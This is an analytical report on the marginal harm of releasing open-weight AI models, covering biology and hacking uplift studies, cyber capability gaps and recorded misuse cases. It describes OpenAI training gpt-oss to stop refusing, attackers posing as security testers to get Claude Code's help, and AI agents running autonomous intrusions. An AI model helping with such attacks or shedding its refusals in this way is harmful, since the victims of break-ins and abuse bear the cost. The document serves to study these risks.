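The difference between the two success rates is the uplift. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and 0.2% succeed, which is two break-ins. A new model raises the rate to 0.3%, or three break-ins, so the release adds one a year. If an equally good model would have appeared four months later anyway, the release adds only a third of a break-in. If each break-in does $3 million of damage, the release adds $1 million of damage. If hospitals' security staff use the model in those four months to prevent $400,000 of damage that they could not otherwise have prevented, the added harm is $600,000. If they prevent more than $1 million, the release has made hospitals safer.

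The formula assumes that the number of attempts stays the same, but more people may try if the tool is free and easy to use. If attempts rise to 1,500, the release raises the expected number of break-ins from two a year to 4.5, an increase of 2.5 rather than the one that the formula gives. Testing the model wouldn't reveal this, because the uplift per attempt hasn't changed. The error is probably largest for crimes such as fraud and making fake nudes, which many people would commit if they took less effort.

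Nobody knows most of these numbers for any real release, but the formula still helps readers check an argument about risk by showing which number is missing.

### What earlier studies left out

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose six steps for anyone who claims that open-weight models make some kind of misuse worse:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
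2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence that open-weight models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. Four of the seven, on phishing, hacking, disinformation and biological weapons, had no evidence for the fourth step. Researchers may show, for example, that a model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses but not check whether the same information is on Wikipedia. Such a study can't show on its own that open-weight models add to the risk, though Kapoor and colleagues stress that it isn't necessarily wrong.

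They also assessed two cases themselves. They found a considerable marginal risk for fake nudes. People had long been able to make such pictures with Photoshop, but anyone can fine-tune an open-weight image generator on a particular woman and share the result with people who have no skill. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because hackers already had tools for this and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open-weight models.

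The second verdict is now out of date. It depended on defenders keeping their advantage in tools and on better models not greatly changing the balance between attack and defence. By 2026 CrowdStrike was finding DeepSeek's open-weight models on hackers' servers. The six steps are still sound, though Kapoor and colleagues say they are not enough to decide on a release. The steps provide no way to weigh the risk against the benefits, and they can't cover harms nobody has thought of yet.

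### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff simulated a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing power, who could retrain the larger gpt-oss model but not build one like it from scratch.

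The researchers first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its other abilities. They then trained one specialised version to solve biology problems using web search, including finding errors that another model had planted in laboratory instructions. They trained a second version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant hacks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

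The biology version improved a lot, partly because it no longer refused. It beat human experts on long written questions about making biological weapons, but was still worse than experts at troubleshooting failed laboratory procedures. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about as well as OpenAI's hosted model o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. The hacking version hardly improved and scored below o3 on every test. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological risk from open-weight models, and say this contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

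The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates the harm that releasing gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not give its rivals' models the same harmful training. The comparison with o3 understates it. In the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get through jailbreaks. But an attacker using the public o3 would also have faced OpenAI's filters and could have lost their account, while nobody can ban a person from running gpt-oss at home.

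Wallace and colleagues list further reasons a real attacker might do better than they did. The researchers used fairly little training data and simple tools, and they did not add back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Test scores also don't measure how many people will use a model. Even if gpt-oss and Kimi K2, one of the open-weight models in the comparison, were equally capable, far more people could run gpt-oss because it is much smaller.

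### Novices in a biology laboratory

A model can do well on written tests without helping anybody in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether models do help there. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and they had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was harmless and carried a fluorescent protein. Half the participants could use the internet but no AI, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

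Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, though chance could plausibly explain that difference. People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure. But the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

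The models may still have made a difference. The trial's planners assumed that 19% of people would succeed without AI and 40% with it, but so few succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

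In the invented example, where 0.2% of 1,000 attempts succeed without the model, a multiplier of 1.4 would add 0.8 successes a year. The bottom of the range would prevent about half a success, and the top would add more than three. The trial can't show whether the number of extra successes is closer to zero or three. That uncertainty would be tolerable for burglary, but the difference is enormous for a virus that could kill millions of people.

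The result is also hard to apply to a real attack. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy anything suspicious, which made their work easier. But they had only 156 hours each and could not ask an expert for help. The models also dated from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

AI models can do much more of the work themselves in hacking than in a laboratory. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study at RAND, a research institute, found no statistically significant uplift when people used AI for hacking tasks. People struggled even with its help. By April 2026, AI agents had made hacking abilities much more widely available, including to people without special expertise. A software agent doesn't need manual skill or sterile equipment,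 so there is less reason to expect a large gap between what it can do in a test and what it can do for a novice.

### The "already available" argument

Developers who publish weights often say that criminals could already get something just as good. Spelled out, the argument goes:

1. People who would misuse the new model can already get an equally useful tool.
2. If they can, the release won't change how many of them try to do harm, how often they succeed or how much damage they do.
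3. Therefore the release adds no harm.
4. A release that adds no harm and brings some benefit is worth making.
5. Therefore, if the new model brings some benefit, its developer should publish it.

The argument is valid, and its first two premises are sometimes true, as with an image generator slightly worse than the ones people already download.

The claim that a capability is already available is often weaker than it sounds, because "available" can mean very different things. A criminal can use a hosted model only until the provider notices, and a trillion-parameter model is available only to people who can pay for the chips to run it. A fact in a specialist journal is available only to people who know which journal to look in. A release can also add harm when an older tool is just as capable, because the new one may be cheaper or easier to use, which can raise the number of attempts.

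Many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose developers publish two models a month, and each raises the criminals' success rate by 5% of its previous level. If criminals start with two successes a year, the first release adds only a tenth of a success per year. After 24 releases, the total is about 6.5 successes a year, more than three times the original number. Yet every developer could truthfully have said that its model was hardly more dangerous than the last one. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning about their own comparison, and say developers should also consider absolute risk in case a series of releases gradually reaches a dangerous level without a clear jump at any one release.

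Defenders of open release can reply that society adapts during those 12 months. Banks improve their checks and software companies fix flaws, so a release that would have tripled attackers' success rate a year ago may barely raise it now. This is a good reply for harms with quick remedies, such as phishing, but a much weaker one for engineered viruses, because a new vaccine takes longer to make and distribute than a spam filter.

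The argument also fails when several developers are ready to publish at once. Suppose two companies finish equally dangerous models in the same week. Each can say that if it held back, criminals would use the other company's model. By this reasoning neither release adds any harm, but together they may add a great deal, because criminals would have had neither model if both companies had held back.

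### Choosing what to compare a release with

The right baseline depends on who is deciding. A company choosing whether to publish its weights should compare the likely results with what would happen if it only hosted the model, or waited. The baseline should include the tools criminals can actually use, including modified open-weight models and whatever they can get out of hosted models before the provider bans them. It should also include models that other companies will soon publish, but only if they would do so regardless. If the release would lead a competitor to publish earlier, or give it answers to train on, the company can't use that competitor's model to argue that its own release adds little harm.

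A government writing a rule for every developer has to compare a world with that rule to a world without it. It can't treat other releases as fixed, because the rule would apply to them too. Hong and colleagues compared models with the internet alone, which is closer to what a government needs because it measures what the technology adds rather than what the latest version adds.

A company can be right that each release adds little harm compared with what is already available, and still miss how the harm slowly adds up across releases. A reasonable safeguard is a fixed limit, such as refusing to publish any model that could guide a novice through making a deadly virus, whatever competitors have released. This will sometimes block a release that would have added no harm. That drawback seems acceptable when a single successful attack could be catastrophic, but not when the model just writes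 slightly better phishing emails.

### How far open-weight models are behind

"An equal model would have appeared anyway" is a better excuse the sooner that model would have appeared. For hacking, the four months in the invented example are realistic. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, based on two kinds of test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it used fewer simulations.

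For general ability, CAISI put GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

AISI cautioned that it could not predict from these results whether open-weight models would repeat a large jump that closed models had just made. In April 2026, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete attacks on software by itself. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did almost as well as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests on the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code.

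Other testers have since reported very different gaps. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* covers tests by the security firm Irregular that used simulated attacks. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* covers a test by the company Vals on mock corporate networks. The models tested included Daybreak, an OpenAI model for hacking tasks, available only to trusted partners. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* covers a test that the security company A Security published on 23 November 2026, in which models looked for flaws planted in web applications.

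| Task and tester | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on part of Chrome (Anthropic) | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 attempts |
| Attacks in several stages (Irregular) | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 scenarios, in a different set |
| Break-ins on mock networks (Vals) | DeepSeek: 73% | Daybreak: 81% |
| Planted flaws in web applications (A Security) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 93% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 86% |

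The last row does not establish that open-weight models are now ahead. A Security tested none of Anthropic's models, and it sells security tools of the kind it tested. An easier test also tends to shrink the gap, because every good model scores well on it.

A model can also have a higher average score without being better at the step that matters most. NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a set of browser flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine. The best models did this in 20 of 41 cases on average. Kimi K3's higher overall score would not have helped a criminal who needed that result.

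NIST estimates that GLM-5.3 is about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times. That is a fair summary of the gap in hacking ability in late 2026, though the gap can change.

Open-weight models are also much cheaper. In the Vals test, an attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. CrowdStrike concluded that the cost of tokens is the main limit on larger hacking campaigns. If so, a somewhat weaker model at a tenth of the price could add more harm than a better one, because attackers could afford many more attempts.

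### How long defenders have to patch

If defenders can use a powerful closed model first, the lag gives them time to find and repair flaws before criminals have an open-weight model that can find the same ones. Anthropic tried to use the lag this way by giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, and that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's are now available to attackers. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their estimate of GLM-5.3's ability broadly agrees with NIST's.

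Finding a flaw protects users only once they have installed the repair. Suppose the head start is 120 days, a company takes 60 days to write and test a repair, and the repair takes another 30 days to reach most users. Those users are then protected a month before an equally capable open-weight model comes out. A hospital that updates its scanners once a year probably won't be protected in time.

Publishing a repair can help attackers. Many programs, including the Firefox browser, are developed in public, so anyone can see a change to the code before the update reaches users. An attacker can study the change, work out which flaw it repairs, and attack people who don't have the update yet. Security researchers call the delay between the public change and the user's update the patch gap. It is separate from the months that open-weight models take to catch up, but better open-weight models make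 it more dangerous.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 access to Firefox's published security fixes and asked it to attack versions that did not yet include them. For about $1,000 of computing, it built web pages that could read files on any visitor's computer. The attacks worked on all six Firefox releases they tried. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) adds that each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours to build and also relied on an unpublished flaw. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed that flaw on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it.

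A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, so the result doesn't apply to all software. But it does show that the head start can also help attackers, because each flaw that defenders find and repair in public gives hints to anyone with a capable open-weight model. Epoch AI recommends getting repairs to users sooner and not publishing repairs at the same time for flaws that an attacker could combine.

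### What defenders gain from the same model

The last term of the formula must also be measured against what would have happened without the release. If a bank's security team uses an open-weight model to find a flaw it could have found with Claude, the discovery doesn't count as a benefit of the release.

Defenders sometimes need an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did when hosted models refused to help investigate its break-in. Open-weight models can also be cheaper. Infosecurity Magazine reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost 81 cents per confirmed flaw in A Security's test, while the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. These figures leave out part of the cost of a full scan, but a small charity or a volunteer programmer may be able to afford only the cheaper model. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai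 won a three-month contest in the summer of 2026 by using Z.ai's models to find holes in the live networks of organisations such as banks and airlines.

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a letter that July, quoted by CBS News, that defenders "need access to models with comparable capabilities" to those that attackers use. Their argument supports giving defenders good models, but it doesn't show that everyone else must have them. A provider can verify a bank and give it a less restricted hosted model, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Such programmes are less helpful to volunteers, who may not pass the checks or be able to pay.

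It is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told The Next Web that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, another source in that article, calls this overstated. Experts in Metz's article expect more attacks soon and a better balance later, as defences improve. This seems plausible, because an attacker can use a new model the day it comes out, while defenders must first get their fixes to users.

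### Would an open-weight Mythos have been a disaster?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that "it would be an actual disaster" if criminals got the model. Anthropic wrote that if such abilities spread to careless or hostile people, the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos if criminals got the model, because attackers could exploit unknown flaws in essentially all software.

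Nathan Lambert, who writes about open-weight models, came to think these warnings were exaggerated. In the autumn he argued that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought the release would have sped up the hacking that was already happening. His main evidence was GLM-5.3, which in his view had crossed the same threshold. More than a month after anyone could download it, he saw little public evidence that much had changed.

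Lambert (2026) is less sure in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October. By then the month was being called "Black October" after a wave of critical software flaws and reported hacks. He largely stands by his claim but says he is nervous about it, and he doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive change in how the whole industry works with software. He still expects people to muddle through. He also points out that finding a flaw like the one in Firefox is only one step towards harm, because the attacker must then get victims to visit a web page that exploits it.

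The release of GLM-5.3 is the closest thing to a test of Lambert's original claim, but the conditions favoured his claim. When Z.ai published the model in August, selected defenders had already been using Mythos to find flaws for about four months. If Mythos had been released with open weights in April, criminals and defenders would have got it on the same day, before fixes for those flaws existed. The hospital that was slow to install updates would have been no worse off, but many other organisations would have been. The test also lasted only a month, and criminals need time to build a new model into their methods.

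The events of October don't prove the pessimists right either. More flaws are being disclosed partly because defenders are finding them, and Lambert takes reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system is working. Wiblin spoke of an actual disaster, but as of 30 October Lambert thought the trouble was confined to organisations that run large digital products. The evidence so far fits Mowshowitz's prediction of chaos better than Wiblin's disaster or Lambert's "fine", though the chaos has been milder than Mowshowitz's wording suggests.

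## What the recorded cases show

A recorded harm is good evidence about the effects of releasing a model only if we know which model was involved, how the offender got access to it, and whether the harm depended on that kind of access. Records seldom cover all three. If the police find fake nudes on a man's laptop, they may identify the image generator he downloaded, but they will rarely know whether he would have used a website to make the images if he couldn't have downloaded it.

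### Sexual images from downloadable models

The evidence is best for sexual images, partly because many of the tools for making them are on public websites, where researchers can count them. These sites offer complete image generators as well as add-ons, small files that adjust a generator's weights so that it can draw a particular person or act. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for imitating identifiable people, many of them add-ons. People had downloaded these variants nearly 15 million times since November 2022. About 96% of the variants imitated women, and the targets included Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers as well as celebrities. Making a variant could take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes.

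Anyone who runs these add-ons, including a website owner who runs them for customers, needs the weights of a generator such as Stable Diffusion or Flux. Some downloads were probably for harmless fan pictures, although many listings suggested sexual use. The study is strong evidence that the tools are plentiful, but it doesn't show how many women they have harmed.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it taken down, counts images and videos rather than the tools used to make them. It found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024, and classed about two-thirds of them in the most severe category under British law. Better searching alone is unlikely to explain the increase. Analysts can rarely tell from a video which model made it, so most of the evidence on models comes from offenders'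 conversations. The charity's analysts have read forums where offenders recommend freely available models that run offline, and some describe training them on pictures of real victims.

A much broader study, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covers every kind of AI harm to children. It classified 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which an AI system harmed a child or plausibly could have. The harm was sexualization in 316 incidents and sexual exploitation in another 131, together about a third of the total. The main cause was malicious use in 228 incidents and technical failure in only 196. In another 398, it was the use of a system in an unsuitable setting, such as a Snapchat chatbot that discussed adult topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

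These figures can't be divided between downloaded and hosted models because the study did not record which model was involved or how people accessed it. It also recorded only the cause closest to the harm, which tends to leave out the developer's decision to release the model. The two people who classified the incidents agreed only moderately about causes, so Jiao and colleagues treat those results as provisional.

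Most of the incident reports came from a monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. These reports are often vague about how people accessed the model. For example, *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Used for Non-Consensual Pornography and Misinformation* leaves unclear whether the people who made fake nudes in 2022 had downloaded the model or used it on a website.

Some cases can involve both a hosted service and downloaded weights. Jiao and colleagues describe how pupils at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial hosted app in 2023 to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes, which then spread through messaging groups. The app's makers may well have built it on downloaded weights, since all the nudity tools identified in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* were built that way. If so, the release of the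 weights made it possible to build an app that schoolchildren could easily use for this abuse.

### Grok as a hosted comparison

Grok, a chatbot on the social network X, produced huge numbers of sexual images without anyone downloading the model. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users replied to photographs of women, and sometimes girls, by asking Grok to put them in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok often did so and posted the result publicly in the same conversation.

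The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 pictures that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted people in swimwear and underwear as well as nudes, so its total is not comparable with the Internet Watch Foundation's count of criminal material.

In this case the model and the kind of access are both known, since Grok runs on the computers of its developer, xAI. The harm depended heavily on that access. On X, a user had to type only one sentence, and the picture appeared where the woman and her followers would see it. Anyone who wanted a fake picture of a colleague could already have downloaded Stable Diffusion, but it takes some trouble to set up, and many of the people who made these images would probably never have installed an image generator.

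Within weeks, xAI restricted the feature on X to paying subscribers, and in mid-January X said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Journalists who tested it afterwards could still get some such pictures, but xAI could keep tightening the restrictions. xAI acted only after the images had spread, although they were easy to foresee. By the working definition, Grok was an unsafe exposure during those weeks even though nobody outside xAI had the weights.

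### Vapor Panda and DeepSeek

After a cyberattack, investigators may know which model the attackers used but not how they gained access to it, as in the case of Vapor Panda, an espionage group linked to China. On 17 October 2026 the group began using ARTEX, a program that directs AI agents through the stages of a break-in, from looking for weak points to stealing data. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* reports that CrowdStrike connected a single ARTEX control server to attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries and telecoms providers. Nineteen of the targeted organisations were based in the United States (National Law Review, 2026).

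CrowdStrike's report confirms follow-on activity at nine organisations, where the group installed a backdoor, a hidden way to get back in. But The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) says the company told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets were compromised. That figure includes organisations where CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attackers got in. It is an estimate that may turn out to be right, but the nine confirmed cases are more reliable for now.

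The AI mainly made the group faster. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that a person typing commands can enter up to 40 an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500. A human operator still chose the targets and intervened with instructions in Chinese. For an attack on a Greek government body, the operator also gave the agent a stolen copy of a mail server's directory from 2022, containing keys that probably hadn't changed since. The agent used the keys to forge an administrator's credentials and read people's mail. Changing the keys would have blocked that route whatever model the group used.

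ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. DeepSeek publishes its weights and also sells access through an API, so the name alone doesn't show whether the group ran the model itself or used a hosted version. The ARTEX settings may not show this either, since iTnews reports that ARTEX can connect to any service that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Those services include DeepSeek's own API, many companies that host other developers' models, and much of the software for running a model at home.

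Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* says the hackers may have run models themselves to save money, because a single intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens. This is a guess based on costs, and nobody has reported finding the machines they would have used.

The case therefore does not show that open weights caused the harm. If Vapor Panda used DeepSeek's API, it misused a hosted model, and DeepSeek could have looked for the attacks in its traffic and closed the accounts. If the group rented the model from another host, that host could have done the same, although it would have needed the published weights to offer the model. If the group ran its own copy, nobody could have intervened.

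ARTEX itself more clearly gave attackers something to reuse. A developer known as Autumn-27 published the program in July 2026 and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse. By then other people had copies, and translated and commercial versions are still circulating. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) quotes an FBI warning that the program lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on many targets.

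Even so, it is hard to say how much ARTEX added, because similar free programs already existed. Help Net Security describes Chinese-speaking attackers who used one of them, CyberStrikeAI, against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. They broke in by hand, then waited two weeks before installing the agent. The agent took over the accounts that controlled the network in three to four days.

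### Storm-0940 and the 2,250 customers

Microsoft's report on a separate group, Storm-0940, gives even less detail about the model. The company attributes an October 2026 attack on the software firm ConnectWise to this group, which it describes as aligned with the Chinese state. ConnectWise sells a backup service that customers authorize to access their Microsoft accounts. Storm-0940 stole the service's credentials, so it could try to enter those accounts without anybody's password. It used ARTEX to automate the attempts. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that ARTEX "can use any AI model". The public accounts do not name the model Storm-0940 used, so linking the attack to DeepSeek, or to open weights, would be a guess.

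The reported size of the attack grew as the story spread. Microsoft wrote that the group tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' systems. Infobae's *Hackers vinculados a China usaron un sistema de IA* (2026) reports that more than 2,250 companies were breached. According to The Vanguard USA's summary of the FBI's alert, the attack gave access to that many.

Infobae also gives a firmer number from the security company Huntress, which confirmed unauthorised entry to 162 corporate accounts. But Singh (2026), in *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally*, quotes Microsoft's caution that signing in "does not necessarily indicate that customer data was accessed or exfiltrated".

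Speed achieved little for this group without the stolen credentials. In the days before the ConnectWise attack became public, it tried common passwords on 327 accounts at eight organisations, making up to 2,900 attempts a minute. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) reports more than 151,000 failures and no observed success. The stolen credentials got the group into customers' systems, and ARTEX let it use them on many customers before ConnectWise could react. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026), the group often gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

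### Why hackers choose DeepSeek

NDTV reports that TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, obtained scripts and logs from several hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese government. One group used DeepSeek to write code that exploits software flaws, and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's websites. A third attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek. TeamT5 says it can't always identify which model a group used.

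TeamT5 says DeepSeek is popular because it performs well, costs little to run, can be customised and rarely refuses requests. Customising a model usually requires the weights, but a cheap, permissive API could offer the other three advantages. Kimi K3 is more powerful and anyone can download it too, yet TeamT5 has recorded no attacks that used it. The researchers believe it costs too much for hackers to run. If they are right, publishing the weights of a very large model helps such groups little until it becomes cheaper to run.

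The FBI reached a similar conclusion from the ARTEX servers that attackers controlled. DeepSeek's small Flash models were the most common there, which the FBI attributes to their balance of capabilities, low cost and lack of visible safeguards when the user describes the work as a penetration test.

TeamT5 also says that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began handing routine tasks to AI. The timing suggests that AI contributed to the increase, but the groups may also have hired more people or received more orders.

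Even when an attacker uses a model in a campaign, the damage may come from attacks carried out by hand. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) describes an attacker who used the messaging app Telegram to instruct an AI agent running on DeepSeek. Without further instructions, the agent searched for vulnerable servers, downloaded attack code that other people had published and tried it. All of its attacks failed. The same person also attacked more than 460 systems by hand, and three of those attacks succeeded. A database that recorded only "DeepSeek" and "three successful break-ins" would wrongly suggest that the model carried out the break-ins.

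Hosted models also appear in the same investigations. TeamT5 found that one group posed as an engineer testing a Taiwanese technology company's security to get Claude Code to help it move around inside the company's network. Another security company, CyCraft, found that a start-up selling hacking software had asked ChatGPT to help decrypt messages from the computer of an employee at a Western think tank.

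Many attackers use whichever model is convenient for each part of the job. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) covers thefts of customer data in September and October. The attacker ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 for other work, and asked Claude to find chat groups where people buy stolen Korean data. Two of the financial firms reported breaches affecting 25,000 and 40,000 people. The blame for those breaches would be hard to divide among the four models, and removing any one might have changed very little.

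### Whether a model caused Black October

The wave of software flaws and reported hacks in October 2026 came about two months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. The Blaze's *Another major AI attack hits the internet* (2026) is too vague to link the wave to that model or any other. It describes a threat known as php2shell as the most prominent event of Black October, and blames AI programs in general for searching the web for unknown flaws.

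Several other changes at about the same time could also have produced more disclosures in October. Selected defenders had been searching for flaws with Claude Mythos since April, and some of the flaws they found would normally become public months later, once fixes were ready. ARTEX had been available since July, and other companies had released stronger models, both hosted and open-weight. A disclosure shows only that a flaw was found and reported. The finder may have been a criminal whose attack revealed the flaw, a volunteer using a chatbot, or a company checking its own code.

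To connect the wave to one model, investigators would need records from the people who found the flaws, or logs from the attackers who used them, for a reasonable share of cases. They have this evidence for the Firefox flaw that GLM-5.3 exploited, but that was an Epoch AI experiment, not a crime.

The evidence that attackers are using more AI is somewhat better. CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that it had seen roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month was over. Closer attention may explain some of the increase, though probably not all of it, since CrowdStrike first publicly described criminal use of ARTEX on 7 October and other companies then knew what to look for. The figures cover all models, so they don't measure the effect of any one release.

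### Terrorism and biological weapons

There are few recorded cases of terrorism involving AI. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. The FBI called it terrorism, and US prosecutors later said that records from an AI chat application, which they did not name, showed he had used it to research explosives. The attack probably did not depend on the application, because bombers were finding such information long before chatbots existed.

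There is less evidence about open-weight models. An Islamic State supporter told a chat room that he had researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, but this is his own claim, and nobody has publicly linked it to an attack. In Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, two modified models complied with nearly every request. This test shows that such models will answer, but not whether a terrorist has used the answers or whether they would have worked.

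The published evidence on biological weapons consists of tests, including OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous and the laboratory trial with novices. No confirmed biological attack appears to have involved help from a model, but such attacks are so rare that the lack of a case offers little reassurance.

### What investigators can see

A provider can search its records when it suspects misuse of a hosted model. In 2024 the security company Permiso deliberately published a key to its own account with a cloud service that offers Claude and other models, with logging turned on. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that after about 40 days, hijackers sent more than 75,000 prompts through the account in two days. Permiso could read the prompts and the answers, which were nearly all sexual role-play. A small percentage involved child sexual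 abuse. If the hijackers had run a downloaded model on their own computer, Permiso would have seen none of this. Because the traffic from the accounts it banned had passed through its machines, Anthropic could likewise describe those accounts.

The victim of a break-in usually can't tell which model the attacker used or where it was running. The security company Kaspersky, in its report on the attacks on schools and universities, points out that all the "intelligent" work happens on the attacker's side. The victim's computer receives the same kinds of commands that a human hacker would send. An investigator may suspect that an AI was involved because the commands arrive so quickly.

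Investigators therefore depend heavily on attackers' mistakes. They learned of the attacker with 460 targets because his AI agent misconfigured a file server and exposed his whole operation. The start-up that consulted ChatGPT had left thousands of screenshots on a public shared drive. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026) reports that the files of the attacker who targeted the South Korean banks had been open to the internet since mid-August, about seven weeks before CrowdStrike published its findings.

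Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign in which agents running on ARTEX stole API keys and used them to pay for more AI requests, which helped them find more keys. The agents sent some of those requests to decoys that Amazon had set up to look like ordinary AI services. The requests contained the agents' notes on their operations, so Amazon could read the names of hundreds of targets. Amazon warned that the agents had not necessarily broken into all of them.

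Careful attackers are underrepresented in this record whatever model they use, and those who run their own models are probably missing from it. Suppose 100 criminals use hosted models, another 100 run models on their own computers, and both groups do equal damage. If providers catch 30 of the first group and three of the second group expose themselves by mistake, the public record will contain ten hosted cases for every local one. A reader who judged the damage by the number of cases would wrongly conclude that downloaded models do little of it.

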